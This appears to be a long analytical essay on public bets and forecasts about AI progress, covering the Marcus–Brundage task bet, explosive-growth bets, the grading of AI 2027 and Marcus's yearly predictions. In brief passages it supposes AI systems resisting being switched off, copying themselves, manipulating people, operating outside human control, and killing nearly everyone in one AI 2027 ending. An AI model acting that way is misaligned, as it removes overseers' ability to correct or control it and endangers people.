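| 95% each | Nobel 95%, the other two impossible | 66% |

The second row matters because the same judges will assess all three tasks. A panel that thinks an AI novel falls short of a Pulitzer will probably judge an AI screenplay just as harshly. If the three results were independent, Brundage would have three separate chances to get the one success he needs, but using the same judges removes some of that advantage.

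The odds are much weaker evidence of Marcus's confidence. He breaks even if he has a 9 per cent chance of winning, so he should have accepted whether he thought his chance was 10 per cent or 99. This supports the note he and Brundage added after publication, which explained that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence and implied no lack of confidence on Marcus's part. Marcus's other statements suggest that he thought his chance was far above 9 per cent. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published within days of the bet, he forecast with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

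Brundage has also pledged to donate $20,000 and Marcus $2,000 regardless of the outcome, and the winner will choose where the $22,000 goes. They said they wanted to contribute to public discussion by making concrete predictions, not to make money.

The pledge doesn't change Brundage's break-even probability if each man would otherwise have given the same sum to his own favourite charity. Brundage is then risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000. But he loses less by being wrong than he would in an ordinary bet. If he thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, losing is as bad as wasting $10,000 and winning is as good as gaining $1,000. If he likes both charities equally, only his reputation is at stake.

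### The tasks in late 2026

The bet is unresolved. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". *2025 in AI predictions*, which checked many people's forecasts against events, agreed that he had been right, saying that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not pass any four. Both verdicts came before the mathematical results of 2026.

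**Films and novels (tasks 1 and 2).** The reading task is the only one granted in the outside check, and only with a "perhaps". For a fair test, the judges need films and novels released after the model was trained, and they need to keep reviews from the model. They also have to decide what counts as a right answer when human viewers disagree. When a reader raised this under Marcus and Brundage's announcement, Marcus replied that nobody expected machines to be magic. He would consider it a great answer if an AI said the matter was hard to settle and gave considerations on each side.

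**Obituaries and legal briefs (tasks 3 and 5).** A brief fails if it cites a single invented case, whereas an obituary fails only if its hallucinations are obvious. But invented cases are easier to prevent, because a program can look up every citation in a database before anyone sees the brief. One reader thought AI might manage both tasks if someone could build a tool that checked a model's claims before showing them to the user, and the rules on tailoring seem to allow that. Whether a brief is persuasive or an obituary is good enough for the New York Times is a matter of taste.

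Another reader objected that an AI might win with one lucky brief. Marcus and Brundage used "reliably" for the novel and coding tasks but not for these two tasks, so the judges will have to decide how many good examples to require and whether the developer may choose them.

**Video games (task 4).** *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80 per cent chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or something equally difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special fine-tuning. This was the easier of its two forecasts about games, and it is a lower standard than the bet's, since Pokémon is an old game that people have written about at length and the bet requires an AI that can learn almost any new game within hours. Even some people who doubt that AI will advance quickly expect it to meet the bet's standard. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts a general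 acknowledgement that language models have plateaued, but also that by the end of 2027 AI will beat a wide variety of games it has not played before. The judges will need to choose a sample of games, and to decide whether an AI that plays a thousand copies at once for an hour has learned the game "within hours".

**Code (task 6).** Companies now rely heavily on AI to write software. In October 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that the amount of code written at Anthropic was still rising exponentially, and that the games company Epic was heading towards having very little human-written code. This shows that AI code is useful, but the task requires code without bugs, which most human experts don't achieve. For example, some of the best-paid programmers in the world write Google's Chrome browser, but the same round-up described a group that used ChatGPT to break into it through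 a chain of security flaws, winning a $250,000 bounty.

Brundage's chances depend heavily on how the judges interpret "bug-free." If they take it literally, they would need some way to prove that a large program has no faults. They could also take it to mean that the program does what the user asked without failing in ordinary use. A reader pointed out that the difficulty of writing 10,000 lines also varies enormously, since a compiler is much harder to write than a blogging site, and the same number of lines does far more in some languages than in others.

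**Proofs (task 10).** In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open that October and which Yudkowsky had tried to bet on in 2021. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. An AI that can write and shorten a formal proof of that size has most of the skill this task requires. The task is slightly different because the AI has to faithfully convert someone else's argument, written for human readers who can fill in the gaps. The judges would still need to choose the 20 papers, run the test, and check that each formal statement means the same as the original, since a computer can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it proves the right theorem.

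**Scientific discovery (task 9).** The Riemann hypothesis is also the best candidate so far for a Nobel-calibre discovery. It was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that the proof had spooked many in the AI industry. Three objections remain:

- Mowshowitz credits Alpoge as well as Claude, so the judges would have to find out how much the human did.
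- Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a proof shifts a paradigm only if its methods turn out to matter elsewhere.
- Mathematics has no Nobel prize, and a strict judge might say that a theorem is not a scientific discovery at all.

The first objection is the most serious, because the condition about human involvement is explicit. That condition would also rule out AlphaFold, a protein-structure prediction system whose developers won a Nobel prize in 2024. A reader had suggested that a specialised system like this might pass, but the AlphaFold team chose the problem and designed the system to solve it. The other two objections seem weaker. "Calibre" suggests a comparison of quality, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would compare well with many prize-winning discoveries. The plural "discoveries" may require more than one, but Mowshowitz describes further proofs arriving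 "fast and furious".

**Books and screenplays (tasks 7 and 8).** AI's writing has improved far less than its mathematics. Mowshowitz wrote in his October round-up that AI writing "still needs work", and in November he called AIs "remarkably bad at it". *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still be unable to write clever prose at the end of that year. The October round-up also noted more cases of undisclosed AI text in the literary world. If editors accepted that text in good faith, some AI prose is good enough to publish, but most published books are far below the Pulitzer standard.

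One reader proposed a blind test in which judges read unfamiliar books, some by AI and some by award-winning authors, and try to tell them apart. An AI book passes if the judges attribute it to an award-winning author. This would remove any prejudice against machines, though it would measure imitation as much as quality. The judges would also need to check that nobody had edited the text or picked the novel out of thousands of AI attempts. Task 7 requires non-fiction as well, and prize-winning non-fiction usually depends on interviews and archival research, which would be hard for an AI to do alone.

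### Forecasts of the winner

A week after the announcement, most forecasters expected Marcus to win. On 6 January 2025, the forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was 83 per cent for Marcus and 17 per cent for Brundage, with 54 people taking part. If those probabilities were right, Brundage's expected loss was more than $16,000.

On the same date, the Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, which is roughly the condition under which he would have lost his 2022 challenge to Musk. They gave 99 per cent for reading novels by then and 90 per cent for formalising proofs. So they thought Marcus had underestimated AI in 2022 but got good terms in 2024. The 2024 bet's earlier deadline explains part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from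 its three prize-level tasks, none of which was on the 2022 list.

Manifold traders bet on a smaller step, whether any AI would solve more than four of the tasks in 2025. A copy of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* from 13 September 2025 lists the probability as 28 per cent. By the two later counts, no AI did so.

All these forecasts predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which gives Brundage a plausible claim to one of the three hardest tasks and puts him in a better position than he seemed to be in January 2025. But if AI still can't write a prize-worthy book or screenplay by the end of 2027, he will need all eight of the other tasks. If each of those were 90 per cent likely and independent, his chance would be only 43 per cent, and 90 per cent is generous for bug-free code under a strict reading. Marcus therefore still looks more likely to win, although one success in fiction or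 film would change that considerably.

### Whether the result bears on AI risk

Marcus and Brundage wrote that their bet does not indicate whether either of them wants AGI, or wants it soon. Brundage favours measures to slow rapid progress, and Marcus also worries about such progress without major simultaneous advances in aligning AI with human values. The bet does not cover whether AI is safe, so its result would not show whether either man was right about the danger.

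The result would be better evidence about the pace of AI. If Brundage's probability was 91 per cent, a win for Marcus would favour the Metaculus forecast over Brundage's by about 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits. A win for Brundage would favour his forecast by more than 5 to 1, or 2.4 bits. Both are well above the one bit Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad. Nobody can score Marcus this way, because the bet does not include a probability from him.

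A win for Brundage would be more informative about AGI than a win for Marcus. Both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus has since co-written a paper that is in tension with that agreement. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (February 2026), argues that success at individual tasks, including open problems in mathematics, is not enough to show general intelligence. It distinguishes flexible competence in new situations from success on a fixed set of tests. Marcus could answer that the bet tests for flexibility, since the films, novels and games must be new to the AI. But the ten published tasks are still a fixed set, and developers have three years to prepare for them. If Brundage wins, Marcus will have to either accept the eight successes as strong evidence of general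 AI or explain why he has changed his mind.

A win for Marcus would reveal much less. An AI could pass all the ordinary and expert tasks and formalise any proof in the literature, and Brundage could still lose because the AI's novels were not good enough. One reader observed that doing any of the three prize-level tasks would show more ability than he expected of AGI. Marcus could therefore win even if AGI in the usual sense arrived before 2028.

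The tasks also don't test whether an AI can break into computers, manipulate people, copy itself or resist being switched off, the abilities that matter most to people who fear AI. The group that used ChatGPT to break into Chrome did something more dangerous than writing a screenplay, but the bet doesn't count it. Good prose may be one of the last things AI learns, so its absence gives pessimists no reason to feel safer.

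## Bets on explosive economic growth

People who bet on economic growth can rely mostly on regularly published government output figures to settle the bet, whereas the judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet will have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book. A winner could also collect after a boom, but not after human extinction. The two camps disagree widely about growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gathers forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

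The low growth forecasts come mostly from economists and the high ones from people who work on AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth of under 2 per cent a year for the next decade. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite forecasts of 10 to 15 per cent a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30 per cent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may divide them more than their views on AI do.

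History supports more than one starting belief about future growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) observes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth in gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual output, has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. A debater in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* adds that several East Asian economies have already had double-digit growth. But those countries were catching up by adopting technology that existed elsewhere, which the leading economies cannot do.

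Davidson defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 per cent in a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same threshold and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. Someone who holds that view could still expect to lose a bet on explosive growth with a deadline in the 2030s.

### The August 2026 bet

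The economist Benjamin Moll proposed a growth bet on X on 14 August 2026, and within two days he had opponents and a partner. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real gross domestic product (GDP) per person rises by at least 15 per cent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. "Real" means after inflation. The bet is really three separate bets, each at 4 to 1:

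- William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000.
- Samuel Albanie, who works at Google DeepMind, stakes $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.
- Tom Cohen also stakes $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

The fast side therefore risks $60,000 in total to win $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20 per cent. Someone who put that chance at 25 per cent should still join MacAskill on the fast side, and would expect the side to gain $15,000. The odds imply only that the side's members give 15 per cent growth at least a 20 per cent chance, although Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, describes them as forecasting it.

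The resolution criteria use the quarterly series for real GDP per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). A quarter qualifies if its figure is at least 15 per cent above the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. The comparison with the earlier peak rules out mere recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 17.6 per cent in that year, but the fast side would not win because output would be no higher than its old peak. Under another clause, only human beings count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

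BEA revises its figures, so the bettors agreed on which release to use. The fast side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, but if a release puts growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors use BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions do not reopen a settled bet. These rules slightly favour the fast side, which would win on a first estimate of 16 per cent even if BEA later cut it to 14, and could still win if BEA raised a first estimate of 14 to 16. If BEA abandons the series or the bettors dispute the result, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors have not yet chosen one.

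The payments rise with US consumer prices from August 2026. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk, while the other four would receive cash. Nobody has to deposit the stakes, and the document calls the bet an honour commitment backed by reputation.

By 1 September the pot had grown to $425,000, according to a post by Moll that Smith reproduces. The economist Alex Imas, also at Google DeepMind, had joined Moll on the slow side, and Albanie had raised his stake on the fast side. If the odds were unchanged, the fast side had $85,000 at risk and the slow side $340,000. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which summarises a post by the economist Arnold Kling, listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast side and Robin Hanson on the slow side. It also put Moll's stake at $80,000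 against $20,000, twice the August amounts at the same odds.

Tabarrok's slogan is that a bet is a tax on bullshit, but he didn't think either side was bullshitting in this case. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he called the disagreement genuine and important and said he would side with Moll.

### Caplan's bets with Barnett and Karnofsky

Caplan, who has also bet twice against the end of the world, bet against explosive growth three years before Moll did. His opponent was Matthew Barnett, who had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both bets.

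Barnett wins his bet with Caplan if, by 1 January 2043, real gross world product in any single year exceeds 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak. Caplan would then pay Barnett the current value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on 27 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett pays Caplan the current value of $500 invested in the same way. Barnett's break-even probability is 500/2,500, or 20 per cent. The bet is cancelled if either man dies before it is settled.

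Barnett's bet with Sanders has the same odds as his bet with Caplan but twice the stakes. Unlike in the Caplan bet, Barnett also wins if the world's consumption of primary energy (energy in fuels and other sources before conversion) exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak. Energy is a physical quantity, so measured growth in its use doesn't depend on the choice of price index. But an AI economy that used energy more efficiently could grow quickly without meeting this condition.

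In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world dramatically but has not decided whether for better or for worse. Karnofsky therefore wanted a bet he could win either way. He wins $5,000 if real gross world product in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined probability of the two outcomes is 1,000/6,000, or about 17 per cent.

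Quadrupling output in twenty years takes average growth of 7.2 per cent a year. If growth stays at 3 per cent for the first ten years, it must average 11.5 per cent for the next ten. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period.

Caplan also judges the bet, and must decide whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either threshold "conceptually, as opposed to officially". He has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as autonomous AI systems building things in outer space, even if no human buys or uses any of it. The word "plausible" partly offsets the apparently serious weakness of letting a bettor judge his own bet, because Karnofsky only has to show that output might well have quadrupled, not prove that it did. Caplan would also risk his reputation by ruling unfairly, and that is worth far more to him than $5,000.

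### Comparing the designs

| | MacAskill–Moll | Caplan–Karnofsky | Barnett–Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast side wins if | US real GDP per person is 15% above its earlier peak | GWP is four times its 2024 level, or half of it | GWP is over 130% of its previous peak |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | End of 2044 | 1 January 2043 |
| Fast side's break-even | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Recovery from a slump | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
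| Who decides | BEA's figures, or an arbiter in a dispute | Caplan | No judge named |
| Stakes rise with | Consumer prices | Consumer prices | The S&P 500 |
| If a bettor dies | No provision | No money changes hands, but backup judges name a winner | Bet is off |
| If the economy collapses | Slow side wins | Karnofsky wins | Caplan wins |

The bets measure growth in different ways, so MacAskill, Barnett and Karnofsky would not necessarily win or lose together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if its economy grew by 15 per cent in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, GWP would rise by only 6 per cent. MacAskill would win, but Barnett would be far from winning. Karnofsky could win without any year of exceptional growth if growth held at 7.2 per cent a year. Barnett could win while Karnofsky lost, because nineteen years of 3 per cent growth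 and one of 30 per cent would leave output at only about 2.3 times its 2024 level.

World output is also harder to measure than American output, because it requires combining national figures of uneven quality and converting them into one currency. Barnett and Caplan's published terms do not specify a source for the figure or a rule for handling revisions. The two bettors could therefore dispute a result of 29 or 31 per cent, although ordinary growth is so far below 30 per cent that these omissions may never matter.

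MacAskill's side gets paid only if the world has become much richer, when an extra dollar may be worth less to it. If it would value that dollar half as much after a boom, its winnings are worth 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and its break-even probability rises to 33 per cent. The bet is also more attractive to Moll's side, because it would pay out when it could best afford to. MacAskill partly avoids the problem by directing his winnings to AI safety, since a dollar for that cause might be worth more during an AI boom, unless it arrives too late to help.

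Caplan tied the stakes of his bet with Barnett to the stock market because, he noted, $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. If share prices were three times as high with explosive growth as without it, Barnett would receive twelve times what he would have paid if he had lost. In dollars, his break-even probability would fall to about 8 per cent. If each dollar was also worth a third as much to him, the break-even probability would return to 20 per cent.

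Nobody puts up money in advance, so the interest that complicated Caplan's prepaid bets hardly matters here. The risk is that the loser will not pay in 2034 or 2044. If MacAskill's side thought it had a 90 per cent chance of being paid after a win, its break-even probability would rise from 20 to about 22 per cent.

Karnofsky's catastrophe clause is useful to a pessimist only in a narrow range of disasters. He could collect after a disaster that halved world output but left both men alive and the banks working. If each man independently had a 50% chance of surviving, there would be only a 25% chance that both survived, and otherwise no money would change hands. If the backup judges (Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma) survived, they could still declare him the winner.

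### Why the slow side expects to win

Barnett argues that AI workers can multiply much faster than human workers. Factories can build computers in less time than it takes to raise a child, copying software costs little, and AI workers could improve themselves while their numbers grew.

Moll and Imas agree that this works in theory. In a textbook model of growth, each extra machine normally adds less than the one before because there are only so many workers to go with it. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears and growth can explode. They also call themselves extremely bullish on AI's abilities. But they think growth of more than 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because five assumptions would all have to hold:

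1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

Moll and Imas don't assign probabilities to these five conditions. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 72 per cent for the chance of all five holding to reach the bet's 20 per cent. But they would probably hold or fail together, since an AI that could automate research would also be better at automating other work. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent therefore understates the fast side's case.

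The second assumption matters because statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. If AI-run industries grow by 30 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent, and people divide their spending equally between the two, the economy grows by 15.5 per cent, enough for MacAskill to win. But if AI makes its products so cheap that they take only a fifth of spending, the economy grows by 6.8 per cent, even though AI-run output still rises by 30 per cent. The rest of spending would go to slow-growing things that AI can't make cheaply, such as haircuts and land.

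They also suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, instead of how fast the economy will grow. People would be twice as rich with growth of only 4.7 per cent a year, and ten times as rich with 16.6 per cent. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts sustained double-digit growth, but a weaker argument against the fast side of the bet, which needs just one such year to win.

Caplan put more weight on politics in his bet with Barnett. He asked how world output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade, and he doubted that even a brilliant AI could persuade regulators. Barnett needs growth of only 30 per cent to win, but that would still require an enormous amount of construction. A reader replied that countries that refused to allow this might lose out to countries that did. That could help Barnett win only if the willing countries produced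 a large share of the world's output. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan had earlier estimated that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise, which suggests that he thought Barnett's chance was well below 20 per cent.

The figures so far are not close to any of the thresholds. EconoTimes cites a Business Today estimate that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the four quarters to September 2026. The same outlet reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year until 2031 if there is no recession, a forecast he considers high.

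### Objections to GDP as the measure

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that GDP is a poor way to compare possible futures. He accepts that richer countries usually have higher GDP, and that GDP and prosperity usually rise together within a country over time. But he thinks they are only weakly linked across the different paths technology might take. Given two random futures for 2046, he writes, people should often hope for the one where GDP grew more slowly.

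His objection concerns preferences. GDP measures prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whatever their income. When those conditions fail, he argues, growth in GDP can have no relation to growth in prosperity. He does not rely on the familiar complaint that GDP leaves out free services and unpaid work at home, an omission he thinks statisticians could fix in principle.

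Trammell's argument limits what a win for Moll would show, because AI could cure diseases and transform daily life while measured growth stayed at 4 per cent. Moll and Imas concede that GDP may not capture all the gains in welfare from AI. The argument doesn't make the bets unfair, since both sides accepted the official measure.

Caplan's "conceptual" measure leaves more room to correct for this, but readers found problems with it too. One asked what would happen if automation made manufactured goods nearly free while services provided by people stayed expensive, and doubted that adjusting for inflation would solve the problem. Another thought Karnofsky had about a 10 per cent chance of winning, much of it from the risk of war. The terms do not require AI to be the cause, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved world output.

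### Which views each result would count against

A year of 15 per cent growth would be strong evidence against the view that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. To use invented figures, if people who expect fast growth gave such a year a 40 per cent chance and people who expect slow growth gave it 5 per cent, it would favour the first group by 8 to 1, or 3 bits. It would not show whether AI was safe or dangerous. It would be consistent with AI bringing abundance under human control, and also with Christiano's expectation that growth will accelerate visibly before the greatest danger arrives. Karnofsky could even win his bet because AI systems outside human control were producing vast quantities of goods for their own purposes.

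With the same invented figures, seven years of ordinary growth would favour the slow side by only 1.6 to 1, or 0.7 bits. That result would count more against people who expected AI to transform the economy by the early 2030s than against those who expect the boom later. It would be weak evidence about AI's abilities, on which Moll and Imas are as bullish as many of their opponents.

Moll could also win if governments slow AI down. Barnett made his forecast conditional on the world not coordinating to do that, but his bet has no such condition, and neither does MacAskill's. Smith cites polls in which majorities of both major American parties think AI is moving too fast. If Congress acted on that opinion, those betting against explosive growth might win without their economic argument being properly tested. Caplan could more fairly claim to have been right, because he named politics as the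 main obstacle.

Slow growth is not evidence against the view that doom will come suddenly. Yudkowsky thinks regulation holds back weaker AI, and that an AI strong enough to overcome it would also be strong enough to kill people, so an economic boom would never have time to appear in the statistics. A pessimist who agrees should therefore take Moll's side of the bet.

Suppose that such a pessimist gives a 3 per cent chance to a year of 15 per cent growth before 2034, 30 per cent to sudden doom and 67 per cent to neither. An economist gives 3 per cent to the same growth and 97 per cent to ordinary growth. If growth stays ordinary until 2034, the result favours the economist by 97 to 67, or about half a bit of evidence. All of that evidence comes from people having survived, because both gave the year of 15 per cent growth the same probability.

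Christiano tried to design a growth bet that Yudkowsky could win. He gave a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of automation-driven growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once the world seemed likely to end before four such years could occur. Christiano found this condition unsatisfying.

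## Predictions recorded without money at stake

A forecaster can publish a dated prediction without finding an opponent, agreeing on terms or relying on anyone to pay. One person can record thirty forecasts in an afternoon, including some that nobody would bet against. But no opponent has checked the wording for loopholes, and the forecaster often judges whether the prediction came true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tried to address these weaknesses by asking many people on both sides of the AI risk dispute the same questions.

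### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a detailed story about the next few years. AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

Kokotajlo had already made a well-known forecast in a 2021 blog post about the years to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, wrote, "He got it all right," but then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

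A story this detailed is hard to score. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group had accepted a lower chance of being right in order to make specific claims. Ten independent details that are each 80 per cent likely have only an 11 per cent chance of all coming true. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, the group's rough median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2028, and Lifland's own was 2030. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the story will be wrong, but its authors can say they had thought a later date at least as likely.

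The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the pace of actual progress with each numerical forecast. If a change forecast to take eight months took sixteen, progress ran at half the forecast pace. Averages across categories such as compute and revenue ranged from 58 to 66 per cent of the forecast pace, which the project summarised as about 65. Averaging the 15 individual forecasts gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84. These higher figures would have made the project's forecast look better, but it had a fair reason to reject them, since seven of the 15 forecasts concerned compute, which it considered less central than what AI can do.

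Some forecasts were too high and others too low. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

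The grade for one measure, the length of coding task that AI completes with 80 per cent success, depended on which version of the forecast was used. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. Two people betting on this measure would have had to agree on one curve beforehand.

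The grade for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was harsh for a different reason. The AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before METR ran an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The project then lowered its estimate of the starting uplift. If the scenario had uplift rising from 1.1 to 1.3 over the year, and it really rose from 1.0 to 1.1, the actual rise would be half the forecast one, but measuring from the original starting point would show no progress. A clarification on Second Thoughts, a blog that had discussed the grades, confirmed that the low figure came mostly from this revision.

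The project judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but these are easier to satisfy. It called a passage about impressive but unreliable AI agents "broadly accurate" and acknowledged that a passage about how companies train their models was already true when it was published. It also acknowledged that the race was closer than it had expected, with the leading American company zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine. One reader asked which company the project considered the leader, because nobody could check the grade without knowing that.

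None of this tests the part of AI 2027 that makes it pessimistic. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that it carefully graded the predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

In August 2026 the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 as the working figure. It also removed the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench that had missed badly, and the compute forecasts for late 2025. Removing old forecasts makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it can raise the average even if progress has not sped up, so the 65 and 75 per cent figures are not strictly comparable.

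Their largest error in that round was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right about the survey, but forecasters rarely question a measure when it supports their prediction. They acknowledged this kind of risk in a footnote to the same update, which says they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs to their model.

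Kokotajlo uses the grades to correct his forecast. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI able to replace the programmers at a leading AI company would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. This correction assumes that events will still follow the scenario, only more slowly. Taylor Lunt, who wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* in reply to the scenario, expects language models to plateau, in which case the later chapters would not happen without a new kind of AI. Matthew Barnett predicted in 2025 that AI 2027 would feel roughly correct until about 2029, even though he expected no year of 15 per cent economic growth in the United States before 2030. If someone with his expectations thinks the early chapters will look right, the accuracy of those chapters is weak evidence for the later ones.

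The August update also made the project's forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This clarifies the forecasts, but nobody will be able to score the predicted dates if governments or companies slow AI down.

### Marcus's yearly lists

Gary Marcus, who expects slower progress, publishes a list of predictions each year and reviews the previous year's list himself. He wrote 25 for 2025 and sorted them into high, medium and low confidence without giving probabilities. At the end of the year he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

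A reader can't tell from the list what probability "high confidence" meant, and so can't judge whether this was a good result. If it meant 80 per cent, he should have expected 13 or 14 successes, and 16 suggests he was too cautious. If it meant 95 per cent, he should have expected 16. If it meant 99.9 per cent, one failure in 17 would be a sign of overconfidence.

Marcus predicted with high confidence that generative AI would continue to hallucinate, that copyright lawsuits would continue and that the United States would still have very little regulation to protect consumers from generative AI. Most people who followed AI would have agreed with all three, so being right about them does not favor his view over theirs. His prediction that there would be no AGI in 2025 was riskier, because Elon Musk had guessed that there would be.

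Few outside sources have checked the list. *2025 in AI predictions* graded forecasts by many people but covered only one of the 25, about his bet with Miles Brundage, and marked it correct. It found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, but cautioned that people who expect dramatic advances are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. It also rated as "likely false" Brundage's 2025 statement that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would apparently arrive that year.

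Marcus's predictions for 2024 show how much a score can depend on who assigns it. He judged all seven of his core predictions "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat about OpenAI's o3 model. A critic who graded the same predictions at his request gave him 3.25 out of seven. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, and the critic counted more than 20. Marcus objected that he deserved credit because hardly any such models existed when he predicted they would spread.

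Marcus and the critic argued most about the prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". The critic marked it false because OpenAI had introduced models that reason at length before answering, which he considered a huge advance. Marcus replied that his explicit yardstick was GPT-5, which had not appeared. The wording fits both readings. It also let Marcus count the prediction as correct if GPT-5 appeared and he found it disappointing, and he called the model underwhelming when it was released in 2025.

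Marcus would have earned more credit here if he had given a probability. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76 per cent. If Marcus had published a 90 per cent chance that it would not arrive, he would have outscored the market by 0.90 to 0.24, or 1.9 bits, nearly twice what Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad gold. Because he gave no number, his supporters and critics can still dispute whether he triumphed or hedged.

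His list for 2026 has similar problems. He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so a rise in prices during 2026 could not prove him wrong. Unusually, he also predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for 2025.

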